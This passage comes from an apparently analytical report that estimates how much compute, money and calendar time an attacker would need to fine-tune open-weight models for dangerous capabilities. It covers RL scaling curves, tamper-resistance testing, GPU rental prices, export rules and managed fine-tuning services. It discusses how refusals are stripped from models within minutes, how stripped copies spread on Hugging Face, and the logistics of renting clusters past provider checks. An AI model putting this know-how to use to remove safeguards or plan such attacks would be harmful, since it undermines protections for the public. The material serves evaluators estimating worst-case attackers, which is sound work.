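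| GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | $10,000 | 12% |
| 33,000 | $100,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | 98% |
| 330,000 (beyond the run) | $1 million | 99.7% |

GB200s probably rent for more than $3 an hour, which would raise all the costs in proportion. On this curve, an evaluator who spent $10,000 would miss most of the capability a richer attacker could gain, while one who spent $300,000 would find nearly all of it. Most of a budget of $1 million or more would be wasted on this run.

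A sensible attacker with money left over would switch to a model or training set-up with a higher ceiling instead of paying for the last 2% of the old one, because each ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training set-up. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 by letting the model write longer answers, and from 0.605 to 0.645 by using more attempts for each update. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by about 0.02 at most. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

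Some of these improvements look like mistakes in a short test. Allowing longer answers moved the midpoint from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272, so the model learned more slowly at first and only later pulled ahead. An evaluator who chose a set-up based on a short trial would probably pick the one with the lower ceiling, see its performance level off, and conclude that more training would add little.

Weaker training set-ups break down before they can use a large budget. The baseline that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, or $10,500 at the illustrative price, as more and more answers reached the length limit. Partly improved versions stayed stable for 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours. An unskilled attacker may therefore gain nothing from spending a second $10,000. But when scores stop rising in an evaluator's test, the cause may also be faulty training rather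 than the limits of the model.

### Predicting a larger budget from a smaller run

An evaluator who can't match the attacker's compute budget can fit a curve to a shorter run and extend it. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. For Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores up to 45,000. The later scores closely followed both predictions.

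This test is less demanding than it sounds. According to the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and Scout had made 90% at 16,000. The curves mainly had to predict that scores that had nearly stopped rising would stay that way. An evaluator with a small budget has a harder prediction to make, because the run may end before scores start to level off.

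The result also depends on which kind of curve the evaluator fits. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, on the same 8-billion-parameter run. Fitted to data from between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74, but the actual run flattened near 0.65.

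Extending a straight line on the logarithmic plot can underestimate or overestimate the gain from more compute. Suppose an evaluator had stopped that run at 3,300 GPU-hours, where the S-curve is still shallow, and extended its slope. The line would predict 52% of the possible gain at ten times the compute, while the curve gives 87%. If the evaluator had instead stopped at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, the line would overshoot, predicting 144% of the possible gain by 100,000 GPU-hours.

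Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line and the S-curve on runs that had not yet flattened. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, once on 48,000 maths problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. Both formulas fitted both runs almost perfectly and were often nearly impossible to tell apart, so an evaluator at step 200 would have had little basis for choosing between their forecasts. When the team continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the GPU-hours, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line and the model with added code levelled off.

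Predictions can extend much further in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts for up to 100 times more compute in two environments, including Craftax, a survival game used in AI research. But the forecasts relied on a rating like those used for chess players, because the game's ordinary score was much less predictable. This is encouraging, but results from an agent playing a game are weak evidence about a language model learning a profession.

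The tests on language models support extrapolating by a factor of two to three. An evaluator has to spend about $350,000 to $500,000 to stay within that range for an attacker with $1 million. Starting from a $10,000 run would require extrapolating by a factor of 100.

Suppose a tuned model scores 30% after $5,000 of training and 35% after $10,000 (these numbers are invented). If each further doubling of spending adds another 5 points, the model reaches 68% at $1 million. If the gains flatten soon after $10,000, it might end at 36%. A developer who considers 50% too dangerous to release can't tell from this run whether $1 million of training would take the model past that threshold. The evaluator could still publish both forecasts, which would be more informative than reporting only the 35% score.

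### What large runs on open models have gained

Reinforcement learning at this scale is within a seven-figure budget. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100, for the RL that produced R1-Zero, one of the first open reasoning models. That would cost $300,000 at the illustrative price, and it is 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek used for pretraining. But DeepSeek was training its own model, and a team that starts from someone else's weights is a closer parallel to an attacker.

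Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used supervised fine-tuning and RL to train a 106-billion-parameter base model from Zhipu AI. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work, including side experiments, used 512 H200s over two months. If every GPU ran the whole time, that comes to about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $2.2 million. The main RL run used 480 of the GPUs and took about 25 minutes per step, so each step used about 200 GPU-hours, or $600. Each step would have taken more than twice as long without a technique that updates the model while it is still writing its answers.

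Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on mostly code, followed by RL on realistic programming tasks, with GPUs in three regions. The report gives no total for GPU-hours or cost.

The table compares both results with the versions that the original developers had finished themselves, since those are what an attacker could download for nothing:

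| Outside team | Test | Developer's version | Outside team's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | AIME 2025, competition maths | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Prime Intellect | LiveCodeBench, programming | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| Prime Intellect | MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Prime Intellect | GPQA, hard science questions | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Cursor | CursorBench, Cursor's own programming tasks | 36.0 | 61.3 |
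| Cursor | Terminal-Bench, tasks in a terminal | 47.3 (Moonshot reports 50.8) | 61.7 |
| Cursor | SWE-bench Multilingual, fixing software bugs | 65.1 (Moonshot reports 73.0) | 73.7 |

Prime Intellect's gains look modest for a cost of up to $2.2 million. The company started from the base model, so it spent part of its compute on abilities that Zhipu's finished version already had. Zhipu had also worked on the same kinds of skills. Senghaas and colleagues say that scores were still rising when the RL run ended, so 88.0 isn't a ceiling. The most interesting result for biology is that GPQA rose by only 1.1 points over Zhipu's version, even though Prime Intellect's training mix included 29,300 science problems.

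In Cursor's results, the measured gain depended heavily on the test. The new model gained 25 points on CursorBench and less than one on SWE-bench Multilingual, if we accept the score that Moonshot reports for its own model. Cursor had trained the model with the same tools and on the same kinds of task that CursorBench covers, so CursorBench overstates the gain in general programming skill. But an attacker, like Cursor, wants a model that is good at a particular task with particular tools, and the attacker doesn't care whether it improves on a public benchmark. An evaluator who tests a tuned model only on standard benchmarks could miss most of the improvement.

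### Why the same compute buys different gains

A model that has already had a lot of RL has less to gain from more of it. After 50,000 GPU-hours of Khatri and colleagues' longest run, only 7% of the possible gain remained, so an attacker who continued training the model in the same way from that point could gain no more than that.

A model may still have room to improve after extensive training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute continued RL on a 32-billion-parameter model it had already trained with RL. More passes over the same problems added at least 4 points on AIME, 4 on logic puzzles, 4 on one test of following instructions and 20 on another. An evaluator who saw only the first three results might reasonably have concluded that the model had almost stopped improving.

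A model's score before an attack is also a poor guide to its score afterward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, predicted scores after heavy RL better than it predicted scores before RL. So two models with equally low scores at release can respond quite differently to the same attack, and the one with the lower loss is the greater concern.

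Curves can also flatten because the model has little left to learn from its training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model on 12,000 maths problems, then continued training on harder problems made by combining pairs of the originals. This second stage added 9.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 5.2 on MMLU-Pro. A third stage, which combined more problems at a time, added another 2.0 points on average. An evaluator who sees a flat curve therefore has reason to try training on harder problems before concluding that more compute is useless.

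RL also teaches a model little when a missing fact makes every attempt fail. Further pretraining can supply the fact. Cursor tested how the two kinds of training interact by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then identical RL. The better the model predicted code before RL, the higher its reward afterward. If a developer filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data, a curve measured with RL alone may therefore level off below the capability an attacker could reach by adding further pretraining.

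Returns also depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, RL on maths usually raised the share of problems that models solved on the first attempt, but it often lowered the share they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially on maths problems. The average number of distinct approaches in Qwen's solutions to each question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. The trained model used its most common methods more often, which left it less likely to try the rarer methods that some problems need.

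Additional training sometimes improves both first-attempt success and success over many attempts. On a planning puzzle that Qwen could hardly solve before training, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cursor also saw both single-attempt and best-of-several scores improve throughout its training run. But an attacker who can easily retry might do better with the original model than with one that has had a lot of additional training. A curve of first-attempt scores alone would not show this, so evaluators should plot both kinds of score.

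### Measuring the model during the attack

This analysis requires testing the model during the attack. Most studies of tamper resistance test it only before and after, so they can't show whether the score was still climbing, had been flat for most of the run, or had peaked and fallen.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built a tool that tests the model throughout. They attacked eleven open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, using four different sets of biological or mixed training text. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and the tool paused every 100 steps to ask the model 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. It measures two quantities at each pause:

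- Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong.
- Capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks.

The tool multiplies them, so a model scores well only if it still lacks the hazardous knowledge and remains useful. The area under the resulting curve is the tamper resistance integral (TRI), which the paper reports on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that resists for 400 steps is more tamper-resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state.

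In every model, safety and capability sometimes recovered for a while before falling again, so a study that stopped training at a different step could have reported a different result. Some of this movement may be noise, since a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

Measuring capability alongside safety also showed that one defence had damaged the model. Llama 3 8B protected with Tamirisa and colleagues' method averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. Guessing among four answers would give a safety of 0.75, so the protected model answered correctly less often than guessing would, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. It had the lowest TRI of the eleven (0.145 in the paper's table, 0.161 in its text).

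Small differences in TRI mean little. Changing the attack's batch size moved an undefended Llama model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between that model (0.316) and the best defended one (0.321). The paper relies on this gap to claim that the defended model outperforms the undefended one.

The curve is more useful than the area under it for setting an attacker's budget. A model's resistance at step 100 doesn't matter to an attacker if that resistance has gone by step 500, and the attacker can keep whichever saved version works best. The delay also costs little, since the full 500 steps cover at most 8.2 million tokens, which takes less than a dollar of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model. The practice of measuring at intervals would carry over to a large test, with the compute multiplied between measurements so that a logarithmic plot shows whether the curve flattens.

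### From mathematics to dangerous skills

All the large runs above trained models on ordinary skills, some features of which make the curves smoother than an attacker could expect. A program can check a maths answer or run code, so the model gets a reliable score for millions of attempts. Many hacking exercises can be checked the same way, but most laboratory work can't, so an attacker would have to rely on written questions or another model's judgement. The model might learn to score well on either without becoming more useful in a laboratory.

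Mathematics also has far more training tasks than hacking. Khatri and colleagues had about 200 times as many math problems as the 264 hacking challenges OpenAI used on gpt-oss, so a curve for hacking may flatten early just because there are too few tasks.

Attackers could try to get around the shortage by training on ordinary problems, but results from Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect on other tasks is hard to predict. They trained Qwen and Gemma, Google's open-weight model, on identical maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Their forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on their held-back problems went along with gains on a separate maths competition, but that is a much smaller change of task than going from maths to virology.

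The general shape of the curve probably transfers to dangerous skills, with slow gains, then faster ones, then a plateau that depends on the model and the data. But the numbers from these studies don't transfer. The midpoint for a dangerous skill could be at 1,000 GPU-hours or 100,000, so an evaluator has to measure it in that domain, on the model in question. One inexpensive check is to repeat the run with half of the training tasks. If the curve then flattens at a clearly lower score, the number of tasks is limiting the model more than GPU time is.

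## What GPU time costs and who can rent it

The illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour used so far is close to what an H100 cost in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74 in mid-October. The median advertised price for on-demand rental, where the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, was $3.53 at the time. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so someone who wants a few GPUs for a weekend would probably pay closer to $3.53.

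### Prices since 2024

H100 rental prices fell steeply after early 2024 and then partly recovered. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives a price of around $8 an hour in early 2024, when demand far outstripped supply, but it cites no data, so the figure is only a rough guide. The hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to notes by 2ooks (2026) on SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That article, from spring 2026, says that before late 2025 most observers expected H100 prices to drop considerably as faster chips arrived.

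| GPU | 2024 and 2025 | Early 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about $8 (early 2024); $1.70 on a one-year contract (October 2025) | just under $2 (January); $2.35 on a one-year contract (March) | $2.74 for completed rentals, $3.53 advertised (October) |
| B200 | not given | just under $5 (January) | $5.50 to $5.80 (summer) |
| B300 | $4.55 (November 2025) | not given | $7.19 (November) |

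The January prices and the B200 figures come from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. The B300 figures come from an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, which fits the table. It also reports a 120% rise for the B200, which would take its price from just under $5 to nearly $11, well above that of the newer B300, so the two sources must be using different data.

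A B300 costs about 2.6 times as much per hour as an H100. It does roughly 2.3 times as much arithmetic at the precision usual for training and has 3.6 times the memory. An attacker who rents B300s therefore pays slightly more per operation but about a quarter less per gigabyte of memory.

Customers can also reserve GPUs for months or years, usually at a lower price. The October figures suggest a gap of up to 29% between on-demand and other rentals, but the two measures use different data. Chinese quotes allow a cleaner comparison between contract lengths. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* lists an eight-GPU H100 server at 84,000 yuan a month on a five-year contract, only 3.4% less than the 87,000 yuan on a one-year lease. At 7 yuan to the dollar, these prices are $2.08 and $2.16 per GPU-hour.

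Some GPU rentals are interruptible, meaning the provider can take the GPUs back at short notice. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily GPU rental prices in late 2026, tracks these services separately from on-demand ones. An attacker could train on interruptible GPUs by saving the model regularly, but would lose some work at each interruption.

### What each budget buys

At $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the price in January 2026, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours. By mid-October it bought about a quarter less.

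| Budget | GPU-hours at $2 | Equivalent hardware | GPU-hours at $2.74 | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 | 8 H100s for 12.5 hours | 73 | 8 H100s for 9 hours |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 512 H100s for 41 days | 365,000 | 512 H100s for 30 days |
| $10 million | 5 million | 5,120 H100s for 41 days | 3.65 million | 5,120 H100s for 30 days |

At the advertised price of $3.53 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 283,000 GPU-hours, or 23 days on 512 GPUs. In early 2024, at $8, it would have bought 125,000. The amount of compute a dollar budget buys can therefore change more than twofold within two years, so evaluators who state a budget in dollars should at least include the date and the assumed price.

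Two academic papers from 2026 show what small, harmless training projects cost. In one of them, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. They rented RTX 4090 gaming GPUs for 109 GPU-hours and paid $88.60, or 81 cents an hour. The main experiment took 45 of those hours, and the total covers everything they rented, including pilot runs, setup and downloads.

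An RTX 4090 is cheap partly because it has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Updating every parameter of a model usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which store the parameter, its adjustment and the running averages that the training software keeps. A 400-million-parameter model therefore needs 6.4 gigabytes, and a model with about 1.5 billion parameters fills the card.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models of up to 30 billion parameters to resist flattery and jailbreaks, among other things. They did most of the training through Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service that runs customers' fine-tuning jobs. The costs they list come to about $187, including roughly $140 for 21 training runs. One run on a 4-billion-parameter model took about 30 hours but cost $1.73, because Tinker charges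 by the token, not by the hour.

The $187 excludes about 112 GPU-hours that Han and colleagues used on a shared university cluster, mostly for testing and for training a model to attack their defences. At $2.74 an hour, those would have cost about $300. The list also covers only runs that went into the final paper.

### Large models need linked GPUs

Both projects used small or medium-sized models. An attacker may not have enough GPU memory to start fine-tuning the largest open-weight models. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that downloading its weights takes about 1.56 terabytes. Callahan gives no source for the download size, but it is plausible because it equals about 4.5 bits per parameter, and developers often publish very large models at around 4 bits per parameter to save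 memory.

Just holding the model's 1.56 terabytes in memory takes 20 H100s, which in practice means three eight-GPU servers. The model also fits on one server with eight B300s, which would cost about $58 an hour at the November price. An attacker with $200 could rent that server for three and a half hours and would spend part of that time downloading the model.

Training takes more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, updating all of Kimi K3 needs about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s, before counting the intermediate results training must store. At $2.74 an hour each, $1 million would rent them for 27 days. With LoRA, the attacker needs little more than the memory to hold the weights and process the examples.

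OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs far fewer GPUs. Its published weights fit on a single H100, and updating all of its roughly 117 billion parameters takes about 24 H100s. An attacker might rent 512 GPUs to finish training sooner, but wouldn't need that many for memory.

When a model is spread over several servers, the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and a slow network leaves them idle. Data centres therefore connect training servers with special fast networks such as InfiniBand, so a hundred GPUs rented from a hundred different sellers can't replace a hundred in one data centre. Reinforcement learning depends less on fast connections, because separate groups of GPUs can generate the model's attempts without constant contact. Cursor, for example, spread its GPUs over three regions when it trained Composer 2. An attacker could similarly combine several smaller rentals, provided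 each was big enough to hold the model.

### Contracts, deposits and waiting

A customer with $1 million may be unable to rent 512 linked GPUs for just one month. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes an October 2026 offer of 64 H200 servers (512 GPUs) with InfiniBand. The rent was 132,000 yuan per server per month, and the customer had to sign a five-year contract and pay two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance.

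At 7 yuan to the dollar, the monthly rent for all 64 servers is about $1.2 million. The customer would have to pay $4.8 million upfront and about $72 million in total over five years. An attacker with $1 million could afford most of one month's rent but not the upfront payment needed to get the contract.

Some customers look for shorter rentals. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports a request for 16 H100 servers for three months at 90,000 yuan each per month. That is about $620,000 for 276,000 GPU-hours, so ordinary businesses already try to rent roughly as much computing as a million-dollar attacker would want. But another customer, who wanted H100s for three months in early September, offered 100,000 yuan per server and found none, even though a different batch had just rented for 85,000. Shanghai Metals Market concludes that availability now limits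 deals more than price does. One failed deal is weak evidence, but SemiAnalysis described a similar shortage across the market that spring, when customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September.

Brokers may make short rentals easier to find. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*, the start-up Ornn matches data centres' spare GPUs with young companies that will pay for short-term contracts. Supply can also increase suddenly. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia were offering excess capacity to American buyers in November 2026 after new US export rules threatened their business with Chinese customers, and that the B300's price fell 7% in less than a month.

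An attacker could buy hardware instead of renting it. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* mentions an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan, or about $490,000, but cautions that one quote can't represent the whole market. At that price, $1 million buys two servers. Their 16 GPUs would have to run continuously for 2.6 years to provide the 365,000 GPU-hours that $1 million could rent, and the attacker would also have to pay for electricity and repairs. Buying makes more sense for someone who needs a modest amount of computing for a long time and doesn't want to depend on a rental provider.

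Being shut out of the ordinary market can also act like a large price increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 rack that costs about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls bar the chip. At that markup, $1 million buys hardware worth about $214,000 at international prices. These are purchases by businesses, and rentals may behave differently, but they suggest that restrictions reduce how much hardware a rich buyer can get without stopping them from buying it.

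### Managed fine-tuning services

A managed fine-tuning service removes most of these obstacles, because the customer doesn't need enough memory for the model, a fast network, a long contract or the skill to run a cluster. The customer chooses a model from the provider's list and sends training examples or instructions. The provider loads the model on its own GPUs, runs the training and charges for the tokens it processes. Han and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way without renting GPUs for the training itself.

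Services that charge by the token lower the cost of small experiments most, because customers pay only for the tokens the model processes and generates. A customer who rents a server also pays for time spent fixing bugs. Per-token pricing therefore suits an attacker who wants to run many short trials before choosing settings for a longer run.

An attacker gives up some freedom in return. The provider decides which models and training methods to offer. For example, Han and colleagues used LoRA for every run they trained through Tinker, and LoRA may add less new knowledge than training the whole model. If the service doesn't let customers download the trained weights, the attacker also can't upload them for others to use.

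The training data also pass through the provider's machines, so the provider can check them for harmful content, test the tuned model before handing it over, and close the account. A company that rents out bare servers usually sees much less. It knows who pays, how many GPUs they use and for how long, but it may not be able to see the data or the model.

A careful provider could fairly easily recognise training data containing hundreds of examples of a model complying with dangerous requests. Capability training is harder to spot, because exercises in biology or cybersecurity may look the same whether the customer is a criminal or a university. Monitoring how much GPU time customers use doesn't help much with the cheapest attacks either, since removing refusals can take less than an hour on one GPU and looks like any other small job.

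Identity checks can help even when a provider doesn't recognise an attack. A provider that verifies its customers can refuse those it can't identify, and can help investigators find whoever trained a harmful model. This may deter people with a company or a career to lose. But a state agency or a well-organised criminal group is more likely than other attackers to have a business that can pass the checks.

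### What the law requires

The main new legal pressure on providers in late 2026 comes from US export controls. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on buying chips by renting them in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but had apparently been free to rent time on them abroad. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

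The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to such a company.

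TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. $1 million rents 512 H100s for a month, which is below the threshold. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the calculation as adding together the capacity rented to all covered companies, in which case a smaller customer might still push a data centre over the threshold.

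The rule does make customer checks more common. BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Legal 500 says companies should also ask whether an intermediary is providing computing or model-training services on behalf of a restricted company. The same question could arise for managed fine-tuning.

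But the rule doesn't require providers to identify everyone who rents a GPU, and the ownership checks don't cover what a customer plans to train. A criminal group in a country that the rule doesn't cover could rent 5,000 GPUs without triggering the licence requirement. For most small attackers, the checks that matter are those that providers make voluntarily or under other laws.

### Who can spend a million dollars

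An established company could plausibly afford a seven-figure attack at current rental prices. Prime Intellect used up to 740,000 GPU-hours to train its model from Zhipu AI's weights. That much GPU time would cost about $2 million at the October index price. Much larger deals are routine. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 GPUs in Europe and that Tencent has a deal for 100,000 in Southeast Asia. Renting 512 GPUs for a month is a small order by comparison. A government could rent them through a contractor or use computers it already owns.

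A wealthy criminal group could afford the same order but would have more trouble placing it. It would need a supplier willing to rent out a large cluster for a short time, a business that looks like a normal customer, and people who know how to run the training. None of these is impossible to get with money, but getting them would use up some of the million dollars and give others a chance to notice what the group is doing.

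Small groups probably spend far less than $1 million. Renting one H100 server at the advertised on-demand price costs about $20,000 a month, so a group limited to one server would take about four years to spend that much. One server is plenty for removing refusals from most open-weight models and for a good deal of LoRA training. It isn't enough for long reinforcement learning runs on a model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights wouldn't fit on the server.

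Access limits therefore reduce the number of people who could carry out a million-dollar attack more than they reduce the budget of the worst-case attack. They also wouldn't stop the start-up in METR's example, which trains a model for legitimate research and publishes it, because it can pass any identity check honestly. An evaluator estimating the worst case has little reason to assume a smaller budget just because most attackers can't rent a cluster. The limits have more effect on how quickly an attacker can spend the money. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, an attacker renting 512 GPUs spends $1 million in 30 days, while one who can rent only 64 needs nearly eight months.

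## How much calendar time an attacker has

Eight months is far longer than most evaluations, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can wait. "Calendar time" can mean how long a training run takes, how long people spend preparing and checking it, or how long the weights stay available afterwards.

Published evaluations mostly give the length of the run, if they mention time at all. Volkov reports runs of 5 and 45 minutes, while Tamirisa and colleagues limit their attacks by number of steps. Evaluators usually don't record staff time. Zhan and colleagues counted an hour of prompt-writing but left out their own work. OpenAI's threat model describes the attacker's money, skills and data but sets no deadline. When METR asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about low-resource attackers, it listed compute, expertise and data access, but not time.

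### The evaluator's deadline

METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, or just under three weeks. An evaluator can make up for some of the lost time by renting more GPUs. Running 512 GPUs for 18 days provides about 220,000 GPU-hours. An attacker with 64 GPUs would need almost five months to match that.

Extra GPUs don't speed up all of the work, though. Each step of Prime Intellect's main reinforcement learning run took 25 minutes. At that rate, a team could complete only about 1,000 steps in 18 days, even if nothing failed and it needed no time to collect data or test the result.

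A longer period also means a larger total budget for anyone who pays out of monthly income. A group renting one H100 server spends about $60,000 in three months and $480,000 in two years. Nobody can recall the weights, so the group decides when to stop. It can also use training methods and datasets that didn't exist when the evaluator ran the test.

### How fast attacks get cheaper

Volkov gives the best-known estimate of how the compute needed to remove refusals has fallen. He writes that it took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He compares models of similar ability, all of which score about as well on MMLU as Llama 3 8B.

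Only the 2024 figure is a measurement from his own paper. The 2023 figure rests on private communication about an earlier project. For 2022, he started from Alpaca, a Stanford project that fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 24 GPU-hours, and scaled that up to the 65-billion-parameter version:

24 × 65 ÷ 7 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

This is an extrapolation from a smaller model, based on the assumption that training time grows in proportion to size. The date is also doubtful, because the papers he cites for both Alpaca and LLaMA appeared in 2023. Alpaca is a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the 223 hours is an estimate for fine-tuning in general rather than for removing refusals.

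The drop from 223 GPU-hours to 5 minutes, taken at face value, is a factor of about 2,700. A factor of 8 comes from using a smaller model, since Llama 3 8B matches the old 65-billion-parameter model on MMLU. Volkov doesn't adjust for differences in hardware or the amount of training data, so the remaining factor of about 330 includes any such differences as well as better training methods and faster software.

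He expected removal costs to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. A Financial Times test, described in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), took less than ten minutes to remove the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. That is at least 4.5 times faster than Volkov's 45 minutes, but the article doesn't specify the hardware, so costs may not have fallen by the same factor.

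Further savings hardly matter for refusal removal, which is already cheap, but they would matter much more for capability training. Suppose a result costs K dollars today and its cost halves every h years. After t years it costs

K × 2^(−t/h)

If the cost halves each year, a $4 million attack costs $2 million after one year and $1 million after two. The halving time makes a large difference:

| Cost halves every | $4 million attack after one year | After two years |
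|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 1 year | $2 million | $1 million |
| 2 years | $2.8 million | $2 million |

If an evaluator expects the cost of an attack to halve each year and wants to cover an attacker with $1 million for the next two years, they would have to simulate a $4 million attack now.

Nobody has measured the halving time for dangerous skills, and a fall in the GPU-hours needed doesn't always lower the cost by the same proportion. If the GPU-hours halve in a year when GPU rental prices rise by 35%, as H100 prices did between January and October 2026, the cost falls by only about a third.

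Nathan Lambert, who runs the research organisation Trillium Labs, says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete frontier post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. Matching the best current model may cost more every year even as reaching last year's level costs less. A fixed danger threshold such as OpenAI's High resembles last year's level, so the falling cost is the relevant one.

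### Sharing the result

Anyone who downloads a group's modified weights can use them, so the relevant budget is that of the best-funded person or group willing to publish. Such a publisher is more likely to appear the more time passes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone uploads the result of a million-dollar attack. The chance over three years is then 27%.

According to Volkov, a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with refusals removed was public 20 days after Meta released the original in 2024.

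The intervals reported for 2026 are much shorter, but the evidence for them is weaker. Engenious, a company blog, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B came out on August 14 and that an independent uploader published a version without its safeguards the next day. People had downloaded that version 4,285 times by August 17. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That is his own claim, and publishing a version that works well may take longer.

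Most models seem to have their safeguards stripped eventually. Young found that stripped versions of nine of the ten models in the study were already public. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models on Hugging Face stripped by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort search results from Hugging Face and identified 12,360 collections of files connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models and 8,164, more than twice as many, were compressed copies, which need less memory and so suit cheaper hardware. The study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models.

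Taking the models down one at a time has little effect. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the more than 6,500 stripped models it had hosted in July remained. Users may not even need to download a model. *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (SC Media) describes a company that sells web access to stripped models, which spares its customers the cost of running them.

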